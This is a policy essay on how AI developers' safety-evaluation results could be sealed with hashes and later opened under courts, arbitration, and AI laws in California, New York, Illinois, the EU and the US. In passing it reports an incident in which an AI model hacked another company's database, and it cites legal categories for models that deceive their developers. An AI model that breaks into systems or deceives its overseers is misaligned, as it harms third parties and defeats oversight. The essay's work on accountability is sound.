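*Arbitrating Disputes Involving Blockchains, Smart Contracts, and Smart Legal Contracts* (Michaelson and Jeskie, 2020) points out that many contract terms depend on human judgement, which programs can't represent and perhaps never will. Courts and arbitrators enforce those terms. Michaelson and Jeskie both work as arbitrators, so they stand to benefit from this conclusion, but the Polymarket disputes mostly support it.

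In a US civil case, each side can demand relevant material from the other, including trade secrets. A judge can issue a protective order that limits who may see the material and what they may use it for. The most sensitive files usually go only to the opponent's outside lawyers and to named experts. The owner of the secret can object to an expert who works for a competitor, and the judge decides. For source code, the order often requires experts to read it on a computer with no internet connection and limits how many pages they may print.

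Several authors who sued OpenAI for training its models on their books agreed to terms like these in September 2024. Their side could inspect the training data under the following conditions:

- The data stayed on a secured computer without internet access at OpenAI's office in San Francisco.
- Everyone who inspected it had to sign a confidentiality agreement and a visitors' log.
- Nobody could bring in a phone, a camera or their own computer.
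- Inspectors could take notes on a separate computer and copy them out under supervision.

An expert could read the invented developer's 2,000 transcripts in the same way. The expert's work needs protection too. In a related case brought by *The New York Times*, OpenAI gave the newspaper's side two virtual machines for searching its training data. In November 2024, after the newspaper's lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. They recovered much of the data, but not the file names and folders that made it usable. The newspaper's lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change that the newspaper had requested. An arbiter who works on a developer's machines should therefore keep an encrypted copy of the results elsewhere.

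A judge can also read disputed documents in private before deciding whether the other side may see them. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the Supreme Court held that someone who claims that communications between a lawyer and client furthered a crime or fraud must, before a judge reads them, offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe that the reading may support the claim. A similar rule would suit sealed results. The second evaluator's 6% would probably justify a private reading, but a competitor's suspicion alone would not.

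Commercial arbitration offers similar privacy without a public trial. The parties choose one or more arbitrators, and courts in most countries will enforce the ruling. Arbitrators must disclose their interests. In *Commonwealth Coatings v. Continental Casualty* (1968), the US Supreme Court threw out a ruling because the neutral member of a panel hadn't disclosed that one party had paid him about $12,000 over several years, even though nobody had accused him of actual bias. Many of UMA's rulings would be open to challenge under that standard.

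Arbitration is less helpful to the public because the parties often keep the outcome confidential. The hypothetical developer's contract would have to require the arbitrator to publish the corrected score and the reasons for it, but leave out the dangerous answers.

### Where AI disputes are harder

Scout's complaint that competent people without a conflict of interest are lacking may apply to AI as well. Someone who can tell whether an answer about dangerous biology is useful may have worked for a developer, or for an evaluator that depends on developers for access. A panel like the one Goldfeder and colleagues suggest for escrow would help, provided neither side has paid its third member. If all three experts spent ten minutes on each of the 60 borderline answers, they would need 30 hours in total. A small pool of experts could handle a few disputes of this size every year, but not hundreds.

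Model weights are much larger than source code and more valuable to a thief, so an escrow agent would need security at least as good as the developer's. It would usually be safer to keep the weights on the developer's premises and give the agent only their hash. The developer would then lose any dispute in which it could not produce the file.

Protective orders also work partly by threatening punishment after a leak. This suits trade secrets because a court can estimate what a secret was worth and award damages. But neither damages nor a forfeited deposit would make up for the leak of a dangerous transcript, so the experts should read such transcripts only in a secured room, even if this slows them down.

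Delay is a bigger problem in disputes over AI evaluations than in betting. Polymarket holds the money until the outcome is settled. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei's Time of Death Debated* (2026) reported that in March 2026, people who had bet on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of office by the end of February were still waiting to be paid on a contract with more than $115 million in wagers. The delay frustrated the winners, but the losers couldn't spend the money in the meantime. An AI model normally stays in use during a dispute, and if it does give useful help 6% of the time, someone could misuse it before the experts finish their review.

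Courts can order a party to stop an activity while a case is pending. The hypothetical developer could agree to a similar measure when it seals its results. If a qualified evaluator later reported a rate of 3% or more, the developer would block detailed biology answers until the arbiter decided. Some legitimate researchers would lose access for a few weeks, and the developer would lose some business if the alarm was false. The developer could not impose the block if it had already released the weights publicly.

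## Laws that let developers withhold details now and compel them later

Several governments have now written general rules for AI developers, whereas a court order decides only what one company must show in one case. Under these rules, a company publishes a summary of its safety tests with the sensitive parts redacted, and keeps the full version in case an authority asks for it. This resembles sealed disclosure, except that a legal duty to keep the file takes the place of a hash.

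Most of these rules are new. As of December 2026, California's law and the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models are in force. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties in Illinois begin in 2028.

### California's five-year file

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Its stricter duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), makes these large developers publish two kinds of document:

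- a framework that explains how the company tests for and manages catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with a weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people
- a transparency report for each new model, which summarises the risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators.

The developer may redact what it needs to to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

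The duty to keep material covers only what the developer redacts from a document it publishes. Public safety would be an obvious reason for the invented developer to redact its 38 dangerous answers, but the transparency report needs only a summary of the results. The 2,000 transcripts would never be in the report, and leaving them out of a summary isn't a redaction. On a plain reading, the developer could publish its 1.9% figure, delete the transcripts a week later, and still comply with the five-year rule.

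SB 53 also doesn't specify who can demand the unredacted version. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. The Attorney General can subpoena documents under general powers or obtain them during a lawsuit under a protective order. The second evaluator has no right to see anything.

A large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report a serious incident, or breaks its own framework. Destroying the unredacted copy isn't on the list, though the Attorney General could argue that a redacted document doesn't comply with the law if the original is gone. A late amendment cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. If the invented developer gained $10 million from a false score and was certain to be caught, a single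 maximum fine would still leave it $9 million ahead.

A statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. Suppose a judgement dispute is about the 40 answers that name a technique without the quantities. A court would only have to decide whether an honest and reasonable company could have reported 1.9%. That is easier than deciding whether the right score was 1.9% or something higher, but the public might never learn the right score.

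Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The public can't get these summaries through a records request.

### New York's amended law and the version it replaced

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amendment that largely rewrote it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has nearly the same rules as California's law on publishing, redacting and keeping documents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As in California, only the Attorney General can sue.

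The version that the New York State Senate and Assembly passed in June 2025 came closer to sealed disclosure. Officials could have asked for a developer's safety protocol and seen everything except what federal law required the developer to hide. Developers would also have had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterward, so the invented developer would have needed to keep at least its questions, settings and results.

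Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the first version also went further by banning the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

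The amended law has one advantage over California's. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. Even without a new law, the office might be able to require developers to file hashes of their unredacted documents and test records.

### An auditor who can read what the state can't

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. The auditor may read the unredacted version of anything the developer has published under the Act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or taking notes, much as OpenAI did with the authors who inspected its training data.

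The developer then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report with redactions. It sends the same redacted report to the state, and the Act gives officials no express right to an unredacted one. So an auditor whom the developer chose and paid can see more than the Attorney General. But the Act forbids the developer and auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings.

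The audit happens every year, whether or not anybody complains. But the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed its own framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to test the model, though even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance would. If the framework committed the developer only to testing for biological risks, the auditor could confirm that a test took place without regrading any answers.

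The law firm Akerman compares this approach to US securities law, because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge it. Akerman also notes that neither California nor New York has a clear way yet to check whether a developer follows its own framework.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act doesn't have the gap over who may ask. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that describes how they trained and tested the model and what the evaluations found. (Some free and open-source models are exempt, unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.) The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, can then proceed in stages:

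1. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer.
2. The Commission requests the documentation, or any further information it needs to check compliance, and sets a deadline.
3. If the answers aren't enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
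4. If the evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

For the most capable models, the Office can also start an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. In the invented example, the second evaluator could report its 6% figure to that panel, which could ask the Commission to investigate further.

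Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses a request, gives misleading or incomplete information, or denies access to its model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with more than about $9.5 billion in annual revenue, a 3% fine could reach the $286 million needed to deter a $10 million gain under the earlier rough model.

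The Act also requires officials to respect trade secrets, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it when they no longer need it. The public has no general right to read the developer's documentation.

A Code of Practice from July 2025 spells out what developers of the most capable models can do to comply. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined at the time, but a developer that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the Act in some other way. Signatories agree to:

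- send the AI Office a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release
- include at least five random samples of the questions and answers from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks
- have independent outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator
- keep records of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after release
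- publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports where this is necessary to deal with the risks, leaving out sensitive material.

Five transcripts would show an arbiter what the test was like but would seldom expose cheating. In the invented example, five transcripts drawn at random would include at least one of the 22 rewritten answers only about 5% of the time. The Office could ask for the 270 transcripts needed to raise that chance to 95%, but the developer would still draw the sample.

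The required documentation also doesn't include the model's weights. If a dispute began after the developer had replaced the model, the Office might have ten years of records but no copy of the version they describe.

### Results that only the federal government may see

The US federal arrangement is far more secretive. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any intention to license models, but Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* described the result as a licensing system in practice. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of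 GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The public can't check what the government tests or how. In early November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration was declining to release details even of the framework. Readers of a redacted California report at least know that a passage is missing and roughly why, but under the federal framework outsiders can't tell which results exist.

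Some of this secrecy is justified, because publishing a government's test of whether a model can help attack a power grid would be dangerous. But officials could publish commitments to their testing rules and results without revealing either. If a court or congressional committee later obtained the files, it could check that nobody had rewritten them after an accident. This check would be useful because a government that has let a model through has its own reasons to look good.

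Federal secrecy requirements could also reduce what states receive. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If a federal testing agreement counted as such a contract and required secrecy, it might excuse the developer from publishing some results in California.

### The rules side by side

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | US federal framework |
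|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | published framework and reports, and any redacted text | the same | the same, plus the audit report | technical documentation, including evaluation results | unknown |
| When | by release | by release, from 2027 | by release, with yearly audits from 2028 | by release, then kept up to date | up to 30 days before release |
| Who holds it | developer, for 5 years | developer, for 5 years | developer, for 5 years; audit report for the model's time in use plus 5 years | developer, for 10 years under the Code | unknown |
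| What triggers opening | a subpoena or lawsuit | a subpoena or lawsuit | the yearly audit | a request from the Commission | the developer's agreement |
| Who sees it | the Attorney General and the court | the Attorney General and the court | the auditor; others see a redacted report | the Commission and its experts | the federal government |
| Penalty for refusal | none specific to the unredacted file; up to $1 million for breaking the Act | none specific to the file; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for breaking the Act | up to $1 million, then $3 million, for not having the audit | up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | none in the order |

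In California and New York, a developer that defied a court order to produce the file would also risk punishment for contempt.

### What a commitment would add

None of these laws requires a hash. The developer keeps the only full copy, sometimes for a decade, and an investigator who later obtains it has no simple way to tell whether anyone has edited it.

Publishing commitments to the hidden text would fix this. Suppose the invented developer blacks out 12 passages in its transparency report. Beside each black bar, it could print a 64-character commitment to the hidden words, and it would keep the random numbers used to make the commitments with the original report. An investigator who got the original four years later could check each passage against its commitment in seconds. The developer could also reveal one passage and leave the other 11 hidden. The commitments wouldn't show whether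 the developer had a good reason to hide a passage, so somebody would still have to read it and decide.

The developer could add a line to the report with the Merkle root of the transcripts, the questions and the grading rules. California wouldn't require the developer to keep those files, but if it couldn't produce them, it would be expected to explain why.

A root would also improve the European procedure. The AI Office could pick the transcript numbers after the developer had published the root, so the developer couldn't present five flattering samples as random. When the Office had finished with a confidential file, it could delete the file and keep the hash. If the developer produced the file again in a related dispute years later, the Office could use the hash to confirm that it was the same file.

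Sealing can also benefit honest developers. If the hypothetical developer had sealed, before the test, its ruling on answers without quantities, the seal would be useful evidence of good faith under SB 53.

A developer that must satisfy several governments could seal one file and open different parts of it to each. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and state rules, suggests using the European Model Report as the common basis for audits elsewhere. Its comparison of state rules relies on bills that have since changed, but the basic idea still seems workable.

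### What the law adds

An investigator with a subpoena can demand the sealed files and question staff under oath. An employee who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, which should worry them more than the loss of the company's deposit.

SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents and report certain dangers or violations to the Attorney General. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from this protection, according to the analysis for the California Legislature. This affects evaluations because a developer may well hire outside experts to grade dangerous answers.

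SB 53 can make a voluntary promise legally binding, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. The hypothetical developer could write into its framework that it will seal the full record of every biology test and open it to a named arbiter if a qualified evaluator reports a rate of 3% or more. If it then refused to open the record, the Attorney General could sue. In Illinois, the annual auditor would also have to check whether the developer had kept its promise.

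A promise in the framework is weak because the developer writes the framework and can change it. California requires the developer to publish any material change with a justification within 30 days, but the developer could still drop the promise before a dispute began. A promise made in a separate contract with an auditor would be harder to drop.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project made the first public accusation under SB 53, saying that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if OpenAI's own rules were unclear, it should have clarified them before the release. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office replied in general terms that it was committed to enforcing the state's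 laws.

Much of that argument was about the meaning of a public document, so opening a sealed file wouldn't have settled it. But a sealed memo written before the release, recording how the company understood the rule, could have shown whether the company adopted its interpretation only after the complaint.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover a later hack involving OpenAI. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A model could break into another company's database without falling into any of these categories.

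California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of the hack, presumably under other laws. Members of Congress also demanded key records, "to little avail" according to Mission Local, the news site that published Pho's article. Even members of Congress can't compel disclosure without a subpoena. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have been made public, and New York and Illinois have not yet been able to enforce the main provisions of their laws.

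### Objections from both sides

Developers can fairly object that these laws expose other parties' secrets as well as their own. Martinez, writing about SB 53 for a business law review, points out that companies often license confidential material from others to build and test a model. They may have promised not to disclose it. The law lets a developer redact the documents it publishes, but not what it sends to the state. California exempts most of those reports from public records requests, but that doesn't release a developer from its contract with an outside evaluator. The evaluator could solve part of this problem in advance by agreeing to let the developer give officials a hash of the questions, and the questions themselves only if a court orders it.

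Other critics say the laws require too little. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that work on setting up mandatory audits could have started before the OpenAI hack under SB 1047, a stricter bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024.

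AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report by a group of researchers for the Carnegie Endowment, takes a similar view and describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It also says California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents. One of the researchers now works for the state office that receives developers' reports, and another works for Anthropic.

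Federal law could replace all the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and the White House has tried to discourage state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* nonetheless finds signs of a consensus, as more states consider bills that require published safety frameworks.

The day after the June 2026 order, a leading developer proposed that Congress copy the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then bar states from adding their own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls this "reverse federalism". The three laws differ most on who may read the unredacted file. If Congress copied California's text, the file could stay with the developer until somebody sued, whereas Illinois's text would let an auditor read it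 every year.
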